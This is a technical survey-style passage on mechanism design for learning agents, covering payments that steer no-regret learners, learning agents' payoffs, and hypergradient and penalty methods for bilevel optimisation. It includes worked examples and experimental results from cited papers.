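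If the target is not an equilibrium, a designer who can only add rewards has to keep paying. Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, let the designer change the payoffs in every round and charge it for departing from the original game. They prove that the designer can get no-regret players to play the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a fine of 3 for defecting makes cooperation better by at least 1, whatever the other player does. An agent with regret of at most 1,000 then defects at most 1,000 times, so its fines add up to at most 3,000.

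### What the designer cannot do

A designer with a fixed total budget can fail to steer agents away from a bad equilibrium, however long the game lasts. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove this with a game that has a good and a bad equilibrium. Suppose the designer has 100 units to spend. For the first 10,000 rounds, the agents play any equilibrium of the game as modified by the payments, so they build up no regret. After that, they play the bad equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium under the current payments. Otherwise, they pick an outcome at which the designer must pay more than half a unit, which can happen at most 200 times before the money runs out. Only those rounds can add to the agents' regret, and by then their regret allowance, 2√T after T rounds, is large enough to cover it. The agents therefore play the bad equilibrium in all but at most 10,200 rounds.

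These agents look contrived, and no common learning algorithm behaves this way. But the argument shows that agents can satisfy a regret bound without responding promptly to an incentive. As T grows, they can forgo more reward without breaking the bound, so they can hold out until any fixed budget runs out.

Capping payments in each round is a problem in sequential games, where agents move in turn and the designer sees only the moves they make. The proof uses the sequential Stag Hunt from the previous section, now with n players. Each player has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the only one to choose, in which case the hare is worth 1/2 and the stag 0. In the remaining case, also with probability 1/(n + 1), all players choose in turn from a random starting point. Everyone gets 1 if all pick the stag, but as soon as one picks the hare, the game ends and everyone gets 0.

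As before, paying players who pick the stag when choosing alone would mean paying them at the target too. If everybody currently picks the hare, the only alternative is to pay a player who opens the group hunt with the stag and is followed by a player who picks the hare, because that never happens at the target. With 20 players, a given player chooses alone in 1 of 21 rounds but opens the group hunt in only 1 of 420, so the reward would have to exceed 10 to outweigh the payoff from the hare. With n players it must exceed n/2, so any constant cap on rewards is too low in a game with enough players.

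The designer can solve this problem by letting the largest payment grow with T. If all agents stay on target, each receives a small bonus. If any agent deviates, those that stayed on target receive a large payment P. The directness gap then falls as T^(−1/4) and the average payment as T^(−1/8), while P grows as T^(1/8). A designer who can observe complete strategies, including what agents would have done at points the game never reached, can keep the payment cap constant by paying each agent so that its rewards are as if all the others were on target.

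Mixed equilibria are different, because vanishing payments cannot always sustain them. Take two agents that each get 1 for choosing the same action and −1 for choosing different ones, and a designer who wants both to choose at random. Suppose that in every round the agents play an equilibrium of the game with the designer's payments added, and a pure one if possible, so they never have any regret. If the payments are small, matching actions form a pure equilibrium and the agents play it. To remove that equilibrium, the designer has to offer more than 2 for mismatched actions, and it then has to make these payments regularly.

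The designer can solve this by privately recommending actions to the agents, as in k-implementation. Following the recommendation is then a pure strategy in an enlarged game, so the earlier theorems apply to it. This lets the designer steer agents to mixed and correlated equilibria, and also to Bayes-correlated equilibria, in which the recommendations can convey information that only the designer has.

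### Agents that update from their current policy alone

Huang and colleagues object that a no-regret learner must process its whole history carefully, while people tend to rely too heavily on recent experience. They study Markovian agents, each of whose next policy depends only on its current policy and current rewards, including payments. Several popular policy-gradient methods update this way but don't satisfy a no-regret guarantee.

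The designer knows the game but not the agents' learning rule. It has a finite list of candidate rules that includes the true one, and a simulator for each. With only one run, it must learn the rule and steer at the same time. Its plan bases each payment on everything observed so far. As before, the objective is β times the score of the final policies minus the payments along the way. The designer chooses the plan with the highest expected objective, averaged over the candidate rules.

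The best plan is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan improves the final outcome or the cost under one candidate rule without worsening one of them under that rule or another. If some plan comes close enough to the goal under every candidate rule, a large β also guarantees that the best plan's error is small under all of them.

Whether such a plan exists depends on the rule. Huang and colleagues prove that it does for natural policy gradient, if payments can be large enough and the run is long enough. Under this rule, an agent multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηA), where η is its learning rate and A is the action's advantage over the agent's average, payments included. Suppose the designer sets the payments so that A equals c · log(π\*/π_t), up to a constant, where π_t is the action's current probability and π\* its target probability. The new probability is then proportional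 to

π_t^(1−ηc) · (π\*)^(ηc).

With ηc = 0.1, each update closes a tenth of the remaining distance on a logarithmic scale. The construction still works if the agents' advantage estimates are somewhat noisy and biased. Because the objective depends only on the final policy, the target does not have to be an equilibrium, so the agents may move away from it once the payments stop.

When there are only a few candidate rules, the designer assigns each one a probability and updates the probabilities after every observed change in the agents' policy. These probabilities and the agents' current policy contain everything relevant from the past, so the designer can train a plan based on them with ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulators. Huang and colleagues tested this on the Stag Hunt with agents whose random learning rate had a mean of either 0.7 or 1.0. A run of 500 updates counted as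 a success if it ended within 0.01 of the best outcome.

| Designer's plan | Slower learners (0.7): success, cost | Faster learners (1.0): success, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to slower learners | 99%, 10.6 | 100%, 8.2 |
| Tuned to faster learners | 13%, 7.6 | 100%, 5.6 |
| Based on beliefs | 87%, 10.5 | 99%, 6.1 |

If a designer wrongly assumes that the agents learn fast, the designer pays too little and usually fails. Compared with the cautious plan, the belief-based plan costs about a quarter less with fast learners but fails more often with slow ones.

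When there are many candidates, the belief has too many components to work with. The designer can instead spend an initial phase on payments chosen to reveal the rule, pick the most likely candidate, and then steer as if it were the true rule. If there is always a payment to which every two candidates respond noticeably differently, the number of exploratory steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

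Huang and colleagues tried this with ten agents that learn more slowly when payments exceed a personal threshold, which lets them collect money for longer. Each agent had one of three thresholds, one of them infinite, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The designer can't identify the thresholds from weak payments, because a greedy agent responds to them like any other. Using exploration trained for this purpose, the designer identified the thresholds with nearly 100% accuracy after 30 steps, while random exploration took more than 300. After those 30 steps, the designer's results were close to those of one who knew the thresholds from the start.

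These results depend on the list of candidate rules. If every candidate missed some feature of the real agents, the designer would settle on the wrong rule and the guarantees would no longer apply. Zhang, Farina and colleagues don't need a list, but they have to allow for agents that respond to incentives as unhelpfully as the agents' regret bound permits.

### Designers who do not know the agents' payoffs

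Both approaches assume that the designer knows the game. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, drop this assumption and ask whether a designer can infer the payoffs of no-regret learners by paying them and observing how they respond. The designer can learn only the differences in payoff between an agent's own actions, because adding the same amount to the payoff of every action doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but these differences are enough to find the equilibria.

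A designer cannot steer a learning agent just by raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it, because the agent's response also depends on its past. An agent that has so far done better than every fixed action has negative regret, so it can ignore a new incentive for many rounds without breaking its regret guarantee.

The method that works treats the designer and the agent as opponents. The agent maximises its payoff plus payment, and the designer tries to minimise the same sum while keeping the total of the payments offered across actions fixed. After each round, the designer lowers the payment for each action in proportion to how often the agent played it. This continues until the differences in payments cancel the differences in payoffs, leaving the agent with no reason to prefer any action. If the payments total 2 and the agent values action A at 0.3 more than action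 B, the average payments approach 0.85 for A and 1.15 for B. The designer can make these adjustments without knowing the payoffs.

When there are several agents, the designer studies them one at a time. It tells the others which actions to play and pays them 2 for complying, which is more than they could gain by deviating in the original game. It gives the agent under study a special signal. Learning the payoffs to precision ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε² and polynomial in the number of joint actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove that the number of rounds must grow at least about as fast as the number of joint actions. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, so learning every payoff is realistic only in small games.

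Once the designer has learned the payoffs, it computes the outcome with the highest value to it after payments and steers the agents there. Zhang, Chen and colleagues allow payments to continue indefinitely, so paying 4 per round for joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can count as success if the designer values that cooperation at more than 4 per round. Their algorithm falls short of the best achievable average value by an amount that shrinks as T^(−1/4). They also prove that even a designer who knew the game could not beat that value by more than a vanishing amount against some no-regret learners.

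Payments are essential to this result. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* contrasts it with *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025), in which a leader influences a follower only through its own moves in the game. Such a leader cannot learn the follower's payoffs without further conditions on the game or knowledge of the follower's learning algorithm. The follower can accept a limited amount of regret to thwart the leader's exploration.

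Zhang, Farina and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds the best equilibrium while it steers, with all errors falling as T^(−1/6). In sequential games it has to observe complete strategies, and they left open whether a designer who sees only the moves actually played could do the same. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, show that this is possible under an added assumption about how the agents learn, even if the designer does not know the agents' payoffs.

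To learn an agent's payoffs, the designer looks for the smallest payment that would make each action the agent's best choice. The designer starts with a range from 0 to 1 and tests two payments, 0.25 and 0.75. A payment close to the unknown threshold may give an unclear result, but the two tests are far enough apart that at least one must be clear. If the threshold is 0.3, the agent will mostly play the action when offered 0.75, and the designer can rule out everything above about 0.83. Each pair of tests removes at least a sixth of the range. Every test also carries a new label, or context, and the agents are assumed to learn separately under each label, so credit from earlier rounds cannot distort their response.

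The full algorithm uses roughly T^(3/4) of the T rounds for such tests, which is about 3% of a million rounds and 1% of a hundred million. In the other rounds it recommends actions, pays agents for complying, and improves its recommendations using the latest payoff estimates. Up to logarithmic factors, the directness gap and the shortfall from the designer's best equilibrium both fall as T^(−1/4), and average payments fall as T^(−1/8), so halving the bound on payments takes 256 times as many rounds. The largest payment offered is 8n · T^(1/8). For two agents and a hundred million rounds, this is 160 times the highest reward in the game, but the designer owes it only to an agent that complied when the other did not.

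The result depends heavily on the assumption that agents have no regret within each context. A program that keeps a separate table of estimates for each label satisfies this easily. A person, or a neural network that uses the same weights under every label, may not satisfy it, because lessons from one context carry over into the next. The open question therefore has a positive answer for agents that learn separately in each context, but remains open for other no-regret learners. Yorulmaz and Başar list relaxing the assumption as a direction for future work.

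In their experiments, the agents learned to follow recommendations before the designer learned to give good ones, so an agent's obedience is not evidence that the designer has found a good outcome. In a Stag Hunt, the agents began to follow recommendations after the first few updates, when the recommendations were still close to random. Both agents therefore moved towards hunting half the time, whatever their starting point. As the recommendations improved, they moved together towards always hunting.

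### When information cannot replace payment

A designer who knows something the agents don't might try to steer them by choosing what to reveal, without paying them. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two investors who cannot see whether conditions are good or bad. The designer can see the conditions and wants both investors to invest in every round. It sends them a public signal, following a rule it has committed to.

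Information is enough if investing is already dominant, but not in general, because signals can only redistribute the agents' beliefs. Suppose joint investment is worth 2 to each investor in good conditions and −4 in bad ones, the two are equally likely, and staying out is worth 0. Joint investment is then worth −1 on average. Whatever signals the designer uses, joint investment's expected values after the different signals must average to −1, so after at least one signal, an investor is better off staying out. Paying each investor slightly more than 1 per round makes joint investment better than staying out on average, without any signal, but the designer has to keep paying.

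Yorulmaz and colleagues confirm that adding vanishing payments to the information does not help for arbitrary targets, but adding constant payments per round does. This agrees with Monderer and Tennenholtz's result that every target that is not an equilibrium has a positive price. A round of signalling before the game can still shorten the process by giving the learners a better starting point. This improves the bound on convergence by a constant factor but does not change its dependence on T.

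Steering is harder when the designer has to learn what the agents believe. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) considers a designer who relies on information alone and does not know the relevant prior probabilities. Whatever learning algorithm the designer uses, the loss is at least proportional to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the receiving agent's discount factor. This is on the order of 100 rounds' worth when γ = 0.99, but if the agent is fully patient, the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

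### From worst-case rates to neural networks

A worst-case rate holds for every learner that satisfies the regret bound, including agents that coordinate against the designer. The inequality behind the one-shot theorem holds for each run separately, so a designer who records a run and calculates that the agents' regret was small can conclude that they mostly played the target, whether they used tables or neural networks.

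It is hard to know beforehand that an agent's regret will be small. The standard guarantees cover agents that adjust probabilities over a fixed list of actions or, in sequential games, over the moves at each decision point. They do not carry over to a deep network trained by gradient steps, which can get stuck or forget. An agent that never tries the target action, and so never discovers the payment, has high regret, so the theorem does not cover it. Measuring regret afterwards is easy in a game with two actions but hard in a large Markov game, where finding the best fixed policy in hindsight is itself a hard learning problem.

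The rates also don't show how long a particular system takes. For sequential games, the guarantee of Zhang, Farina and colleagues applies only once the bonus it prescribes is at most 1, which takes more than six trillion rounds in a game with 100 possible endings and regret of √T. They considered the prescribed settings too extreme to use in their experiments, so they fixed the large payment at a constant and adjusted the bonus to the observed gap. In most of the games they tried, including a three-player poker game and a simplified Battleship, payments of at most 8 brought the agents to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of iterations. The agents used CFR+, an algorithm designed to minimise regret in such games, so these tests show that the bounds are pessimistic for well-behaved learners but not how neural networks would respond.

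The bounds also apply to averages over the whole run. With two agents and a million rounds, the one-shot theorem allows about 89,000 rounds off target, and these could all come at the end. The final policy matters more to a designer who plans to train agents and then deploy them, and Huang and colleagues score that policy.

They also provide the most direct evidence on neural networks in this line of work. Two agents with image-processing networks of several thousand parameters learned a grid-world version of the Stag Hunt. Without steering, they settled on chasing hares. A trained steering strategy, which saw only the agents' recent behaviour and not their policies, led them to hunt the stag together. No theorem covers this experiment, and it involves only two small networks in one game. It therefore shows that such agents can be steered, but not how reliably, or how the cost grows with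 the number of agents.

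## Algorithms that compute a design by following gradients

The steering theorems assume that the designer already knows which outcome it wants. A toll agency may have only a score, such as total travel time, and hundreds of tolls that it could change. It can search by repeatedly adjusting every toll slightly in the direction that improves the score. To find that direction, the agency needs the hypergradient, which accounts for how drivers respond to the tolls.

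### The hypergradient

Write π\*(θ) for the agents' response to the design θ. By the chain rule,

dF/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂π) · (dπ\*/dθ).

The first term is the effect of changing θ while the agents' policies stay fixed. The second is the effect of the agents adjusting to the change. Their sum is the hypergradient. The designer can usually calculate ∂F/∂θ and ∂F/∂π from its own scoring rule, but dπ\*/dθ is hard to calculate because π\* comes from the agents' optimisation and rarely has a formula.

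A small game does have one. Two agents choose effort levels x₁ and x₂, and agent i receives

(1 + θ)xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 − xᵢxⱼ/2.

Two agents each choose an effort xᵢ, which earns 1 plus a subsidy θ per unit. An agent gains less from further effort as its own effort or the other agent's rises. The designer wants both efforts to equal 1, so it minimises the loss ½(x₁ − 1)² + ½(x₂ − 1)². An agent's payoff peaks where 1 + θ − xᵢ − xⱼ/2 = 0. Solving this for both agents gives equilibrium efforts of 2(1 + θ)/3. Each effort therefore rises by 2/3 per unit of subsidy, and the best subsidy is 0.5.

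With no subsidy, both efforts are 2/3, which is 1/3 too low. The derivative of the loss is 2 × (−1/3) × (2/3) = −4/9, so the designer should raise θ. A designer who holds the agents' efforts fixed gets a derivative of zero, because θ affects the loss only through those efforts, and so never introduces a subsidy. It is also a mistake to compute each agent's response to θ while holding the other's effort fixed. This gives a response of 1 instead of 2/3, because it ignores how each agent's extra effort discourages the other.

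### Three ways to find the agents' response

**Implicit differentiation** uses the conditions that hold at equilibrium. Let v(x, θ) list the agents' marginal payoffs, which are all zero at an equilibrium away from the limits of the agents' choices. If θ changes slightly, x must change so that v stays at zero. This gives

dx/dθ = −(∂v/∂x)⁻¹ · ∂v/∂θ.

In the example, ∂v/∂θ is (1, 1), and the matrix ∂v/∂x has −1 on its diagonal and −1/2 elsewhere. The formula returns 2/3 for each agent. It does not depend on how the agents reached the equilibrium, but the designer needs second derivatives of their payoffs and has to solve a linear system with one unknown for every number in their strategies, which takes a lot of computation for neural networks. The formula also cannot be used if the matrix has no inverse. In the Stag Hunt, it does not help a designer facing two agents that always gather, because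 small increases in the subsidy do not change their behavior until the subsidy reaches 2.

**Unrolling** means simulating the agents' learning and differentiating through each step. Suppose each agent repeatedly changes its effort by 0.1 times its marginal payoff. If all agents have the same effort x, each step changes x to 0.85x + 0.1(1 + θ). The designer treats the starting efforts as fixed, so the derivative of x with respect to θ starts at zero. Each step multiplies this derivative by 0.85 and adds 0.1. After k steps it equals (2/3)(1 − 0.85ᵏ), which is 0.1 after one step and about 0.54 after ten.

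As long as the subsidy is free, this underestimate only slows the designer down, since the derivative has the right sign and still vanishes at θ = 0.5. If the subsidy costs something, the designer stops in the wrong place. Suppose it costs 0.05θ², and the agents continue from their current efforts after every change, so that they are in equilibrium when the designer stops:

| Steps unrolled | Estimated response | Subsidy chosen |
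|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Exact response | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Unrolling many steps takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store them all to differentiate through them. *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers often unroll only a few steps, or even one, and that this cannot guarantee an optimal design. But if the agents will take only ten steps and the designer cares about their efforts at that point, 0.54 is the correct response.

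**Penalty methods** drop the requirement that the agents respond optimally and charge the designer for violating it. The designer chooses θ and a proposed strategy for each agent together. It minimises its loss plus λ times the agents' shortfall, which is the total that they could still gain by each changing only its own strategy. In the example, agent i's shortfall is ½(1 + θ − xⱼ/2 − xᵢ)². At θ = 0, the penalised problem gives these results:

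| Penalty weight λ | Proposed efforts | Derivative of the penalised loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.769 | −0.308 |
| 10 | 0.681 | −0.426 |
| 100 | 0.668 | −0.442 |
| Exact values | 0.667 | −0.444 |

With a small λ, the designer overestimates how helpful the agents are, because the proposed efforts are biased towards its target of 1. This error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The designer never has to calculate dx/dθ. It does need the derivative of each agent's best achievable payoff, but it can compute this while holding the agent's best strategy fixed, because a small change in that strategy has no first-order effect on the payoff.

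### Updating the design and the play together

A straightforward gradient method solves for the agents' equilibrium before every design update. Liu and colleagues avoid this by alternating one learning step by the agents with one gradient step by the designer. The designer uses the implicit formula with the agents' current strategies in place of the equilibrium ones. The gradient is biased at first, but the bias disappears if the agents catch up with the changing design. To help them catch up, the algorithm shrinks the designer's steps faster than theirs, as 1/k compared with 1/k^(2/3) after k rounds.

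Liu and colleagues tested the method on an emission tax for 100 competing firms. It needed 813 iterations, compared with 626 for a method that solved for the equilibrium each time and then used the implicit formula, and 519 for one that used automatic differentiation. But its iterations were so much faster that it finished in 2.1 seconds, while the other two took 11.3 and 71.6 seconds, respectively.

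The guarantee requires every design to have a single, strongly stable equilibrium, meaning roughly that the agents' marginal payoffs always point back towards it. The designer's loss, including the effect of the agents' response, must also be strongly convex in θ, so that it curves upwards everywhere and has one minimum. Under these conditions, the squared distance to the best design falls as k^(−2/3) if the agents' strategies are unconstrained and as k^(−2/7) if they are probabilities. Reducing that squared distance tenfold therefore takes about 32 times as many rounds with unconstrained strategies and about 3,200 times as many with probabilities.

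The method also fails if any probability in a strategy gets too close to zero early on, so Liu and colleagues mix a small, shrinking amount of uniform randomness into every strategy. When they left this out in a test with tolls on 20 links of the Sioux Falls road network, the algorithm failed after a few iterations.

The effort game meets both conditions, but the Stag Hunt has more than one equilibrium. For games with several isolated, stable equilibria, Liu and colleagues suggest applying the algorithm anyway. It then follows whichever equilibrium the simulated agents reach, so the quality of the design depends on how well the simulation predicts where real agents would settle.

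### Agents that plan over many steps

An agent in a Markov decision process often has several optimal policies, and its best policy can jump when θ changes slightly. Many methods make the policy change smoothly by adding an entropy bonus, a small reward for acting randomly. The agent then has a unique best policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). Q is the expected total reward from taking the action, including later entropy bonuses, and τ is a temperature that sets the amount of randomness.

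Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, use this formula to avoid inverting a matrix. Differentiating it gives

dπ(a | s)/dθ = (1/τ) · π(a | s) · dA(s, a)/dθ,

where A is the action's advantage over the agent's average. An action becomes more likely if the new design improves it more than it improves the alternatives. To get the change in advantage, the designer needs the change in Q. This is the expected discounted sum, along the agent's path, of

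∂r/∂θ + γV(s′) · ∂log P(s′ | s, a)/∂θ,

where V(s′) is the value of the next state to the agent. The first part reflects changes in the rewards and the second reflects changes in the dynamics. The designer can estimate both from sample paths, so the agent may use any learning algorithm that gets close enough to its best policy.

A low temperature keeps the agent close to optimal but leaves the designer with little gradient to follow. Suppose an action is worth 0.5 less than the alternative and the temperature τ is 0.1. The agent takes that action 0.7% of the time, and a small payment for taking it raises the probability by only 0.07 per unit of payment. Once the payment reaches 0.5, the rate is 2.5 per unit.

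This framework covers many agents with different preferences, as well as outside conditions such as the weather, but the agents do not affect one another. In one experiment, an agent walks through four connected rooms to one of two goals, and the designer places penalties on the floor to divert it through a marked cell. The shortest route to one goal already leads through the room with that cell, but the designer has to block the shortest route to the other. At one setting of temperature and penalty cost, the sampling method scored 0.91, while a method with exact gradients scored 0.58 and one that only compared the scores of slightly different designs scored 0.59. The latter two ended up with small penalties that worked for the easier goal. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the sampled gradients, which can push the search out of a local optimum. Across nine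 settings, however, the sampling method had a clear lead in only two, and the exact method scored slightly higher in five.

In a second experiment, the designer set an income tax and taxes on three goods for two groups of households with different tastes. The method raised simulated social welfare by about 25%. A method that only compared scores reached the same welfare more slowly, but it did not adapt the tax rates to the households' tastes.

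A designer who also controls how the agents train can save computation. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues randomly stop most training runs early and give more weight to the few long ones, so the estimate equals, on average, what full training would give. For an error of δ in the policy, this cuts the expected number of learning steps from roughly 1/δ² to a power of log(1/δ).

### When the agent's reward is unknown

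If θ affects only payments, the part of the formula containing V disappears. A designer who knows the agent's temperature can then estimate the agent's response from its observed paths and the payment schedule, without knowing the agent's original reward. If θ changes the dynamics, the designer needs V, which depends on that reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, but it cannot distinguish the true reward from the same reward plus a potential-based bonus, because such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. The inferred value of every state can therefore be wrong by an arbitrary amount. This error does not affect predictions of behaviour under the current dynamics, but it distorts the hypergradient.

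In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) resolve the ambiguity with data that the search already produces. Each update of θ changes the dynamics, and the agent responds with a new policy. A false reward that explains the agent's behaviour under one set of dynamics will generally fail under another. They prove that if the dynamics vary enough and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, combining the estimates from different dynamics identifies the reward up to a constant, which does not affect the gradient. Any remaining error in the reward causes at most a proportional error in the hypergradient.

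A game with three states shows why the designer needs the response term. The designer receives a reward of 1 each time the agent moves from the first state to the second. The designer can then either force the agent back, which gives the agent a reward of −1, or let it continue to the third state, where the agent receives a reward of 1. A designer that ignored the agent's response learned to force the agent back almost every time, so the agent learned to avoid the second state and the designer lost its reward. A designer that used the estimated hypergradient learned to let the agent continue to the third state.

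In a larger test, the designer set the insulation and airflow of a building with eight zones, and the agent controlled the heating and cooling. The designer with estimated rewards did better than one with the exact hypergradient. Kusaka and colleagues attribute this to estimation smoothing the reward, not to more accurate estimates. The true reward was so steep that exact gradients reached about 1,000 in size and led the search into a poor local optimum, while the smoothed reward kept gradients around 10. A designer that estimated the reward only once, at the start, got gradients of around 10 million and did much worse.

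The theory assumes that the agent always responds optimally. The designer also needs a model or simulator of the environment to test the inferred reward.

### Penalties for Markov games

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, use penalties because the usual implicit-gradient theory requires convexity, and the total reward in a Markov decision process is not a convex function of the policy. Their value penalty is the gap between the agent's best achievable value and the value of the proposed policy. An alternative, the Bellman penalty, is based on the errors in the policy's choices in each state. The penalty weight λ has to grow as 1/δ to bring the value gap below δ, while 1/√δ is enough for the Bellman gap. A larger λ keeps the proposed policy closer to optimal, but the number of iterations grows roughly in proportion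 to λ.

Wei and colleagues apply a value-gap constraint to many independent agents that may each have several optimal policies. They require the sum of all the agents' gaps to be zero. If agents are indifferent, the designer can propose whichever optimal policies it prefers, so the method builds in the optimistic convention about ties. The gradient with respect to a payment for an action in a given state is the difference between how often the proposed policy and the agent's best response take that action there. The constraint therefore raises payments for actions the agent takes less often than the designer wants, and lowers them for actions it takes more often.

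For agents that interact, the penalty has to cover every agent's possible gain from deviating. In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, let J be the amount that the first player tries to minimise and the second to maximise. For policies φ and ψ, the Nikaido–Isoda function is

max over ψ′ of J(φ, ψ′) − min over φ′ of J(φ′, ψ).

The penalty is zero exactly when φ and ψ form an equilibrium. Shen and colleagues use it to extend their method to these games. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zheng, King and Lu, 2026) presents PANDA, an algorithm that can work with sampled play instead of exact gradients. PANDA repeatedly approximates each player's best response to the other's proposed policy to estimate the penalty, improves the proposed policies for the current design, and then updates the design.

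In one test, a sentinel tries to catch an intruder in a grid world before the intruder reaches a target. The designer adds small rewards to keep the sentinel out of restricted cells while both players compete. On 5 × 5 and 20 × 20 grids, the sentinel entered those cells less often with PANDA than with three earlier methods given the same amount of sampled play. In a smaller synthetic game, a penalty weight of 1 gave the designer a high reward but left the players far from equilibrium. Weights of 4 and 10 brought them close to it, though the designer's reward was slightly lower at 10.

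Zheng and colleagues also prove that with an entropy bonus, a zero-sum Markov game has a unique equilibrium at any positive temperature, but this does not hold for all games. In the Stag Hunt with a subsidy s, if the partner hunts with probability p, hunting is better than gathering by 3p + s − 2. If both agents choose actions in proportion to exp(reward/τ), where τ is the temperature, they have a single equilibrium for every s only if τ is at least 0.75. A designer who uses entropy to remove the extra equilibria would therefore be designing for erratic agents, which at τ = 0.75 pick an action worth 1 less than the alternative about 21% of the time.

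### Where the search stops

Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to the best design, but only under the assumption that the designer's loss is strongly convex. They note that without this assumption, the algorithm can still reach a local minimum. The other convergence theorems guarantee only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Such a point can be the best design, only a local optimum, or a point from which larger changes would lead to a better design.

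The expected squared gradient in the sampling method of Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues falls as 1/√T after T design updates, so halving it takes four times as many updates. PANDA reduces the average squared gradient to ε in about 1/ε updates and 1/ε³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes about a thousand times as many samples.

Zheng and colleagues point out that Shen and colleagues guarantee a stationary point of the penalised problem, which may not be stationary in the original problem. To connect the two problems, Zheng and colleagues assume that the penalised objective satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. This means that, for a given design, the objective's gradient with respect to the policies can be small only if the policies are nearly optimal for that objective. They prove a weaker version of this condition for the Nikaido–Isoda function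 alone, but have to assume the condition for the sum of the penalty and the designer's objective. They also assume that the policies give every action at least some minimum probability.

Wei and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point too, and give an example of how little that can mean. Two agents each have a goal of their own. The designer earns 5 if exactly one of them goes to the other's goal, and 6 if both do. A payment of 1 is enough to divert the first agent and a payment of 2 the second, assuming that ties go the designer's way. There are four stationary points:

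| Payments | Designer's earnings minus payments |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 4 |
| 0 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 |

A designer that starts with no payments is at a stationary point, since a slightly larger payment costs money without changing anyone's behaviour. The convergence theorem also assumes that the value gap is differentiable at every step, but the gap has a kink wherever an agent is indifferent. The best design in this example, a payment of exactly 1 to the first agent, lies on such a kink.

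The same problem appeared in their gridworld, where the designer pays two robots to end up at less attractive goals. All three runs began with payments of 2 to each robot and differed only in the policies that the algorithm initially proposed:

| Initial proposed policies | Final payments | Designer's final score |
|---|---|---|
| The robots' best responses | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
| The best policies for the designer | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
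| One robot likely to reach a less attractive goal, the other unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

In this test, the search gave the worst result when it started from what the robots would actually do. A designer can run the search from many starting points and keep the best result, but this does not show how much better the optimum is.

Finding the most valuable policy within a budget is NP-hard even with one agent, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee the best design in every case unless P equals NP. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game is PPAD-hard. An equilibrium always exists, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one efficiently in every case.

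### Differentiating through a pretrained network

Thoma, Piliouras and Marris avoid the difficulty of computing Nash equilibria by designing for the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium. It is unique because a game's correlated equilibria form a convex set, bounded by inequalities that are linear in the payoffs. The method allows each agent to gain up to a small amount ε by disobeying, which was 0.01 in the experiments. With that tolerance, the selected equilibrium σ\* changes continuously with the payoffs G and has a derivative almost everywhere. If L is the designer's loss, the chain rule gives

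dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂σ\*) · (dσ\*/dG) · (dG/dθ).

Calculating dσ\*/dG exactly would mean differentiating through a large optimisation problem for every game. The method replaces this calculation with a differentiable equilibrium block, a neural network trained beforehand to predict the maximum-entropy equilibrium from a table of payoffs. A second network, the mechanism generator, takes a description of a problem and outputs changes to the game. The block predicts the resulting equilibrium, and the gradient of the designer's loss passes back through the block, which stays fixed, to train the generator. After training, the generator can design an intervention for a new problem in a single pass.

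Thoma, Piliouras and Marris trained one generator for each of three tasks, using two-player games with between 2 and 16 actions per player:

- In contract design, a principal sees an outcome but not the agents' actions, and offers payments that depend on the outcome. In their illustration, a father comes home to find a Christmas tree set up, burnt down or missing, and doesn't know which of his two children helped.
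- In machine scheduling, each player chooses a machine for its job, and the designer uses taxes to reduce the finishing time of the busiest machine.
- In the inverse problem, the designer has to construct a game whose equilibrium matches a given pattern of play.

They evaluated the designs with the equilibrium block and again with an exact solver. The table also includes results for coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser concept in which agents decide whether to follow their recommendation before they see it.

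| Task and measure | Equilibrium | Predicted by the block | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: gain for the principal | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Scheduling: reduction in finishing time | Correlated | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Inverse problem: distance from the target (lower is better) | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.043 | 0.071 |

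For comparison, uniformly random play has a distance of 0.400 from the target in the inverse problem. The designs helped on average in every task, but checking them with the exact solver showed that much of the predicted benefit was not real. For contracts with correlated equilibrium, the share of interventions that did no harm fell from 79% to 52%. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris suggest that the generator may exploit errors in the block. This could happen because training rewards any design that makes the block predict a good outcome. They propose training the block further on the games that the generator produces. A local search with the exact solver, starting from the generated contracts, raised the principal's gain from 0.05 to 0.29, so the generator's output can still be a useful starting point.

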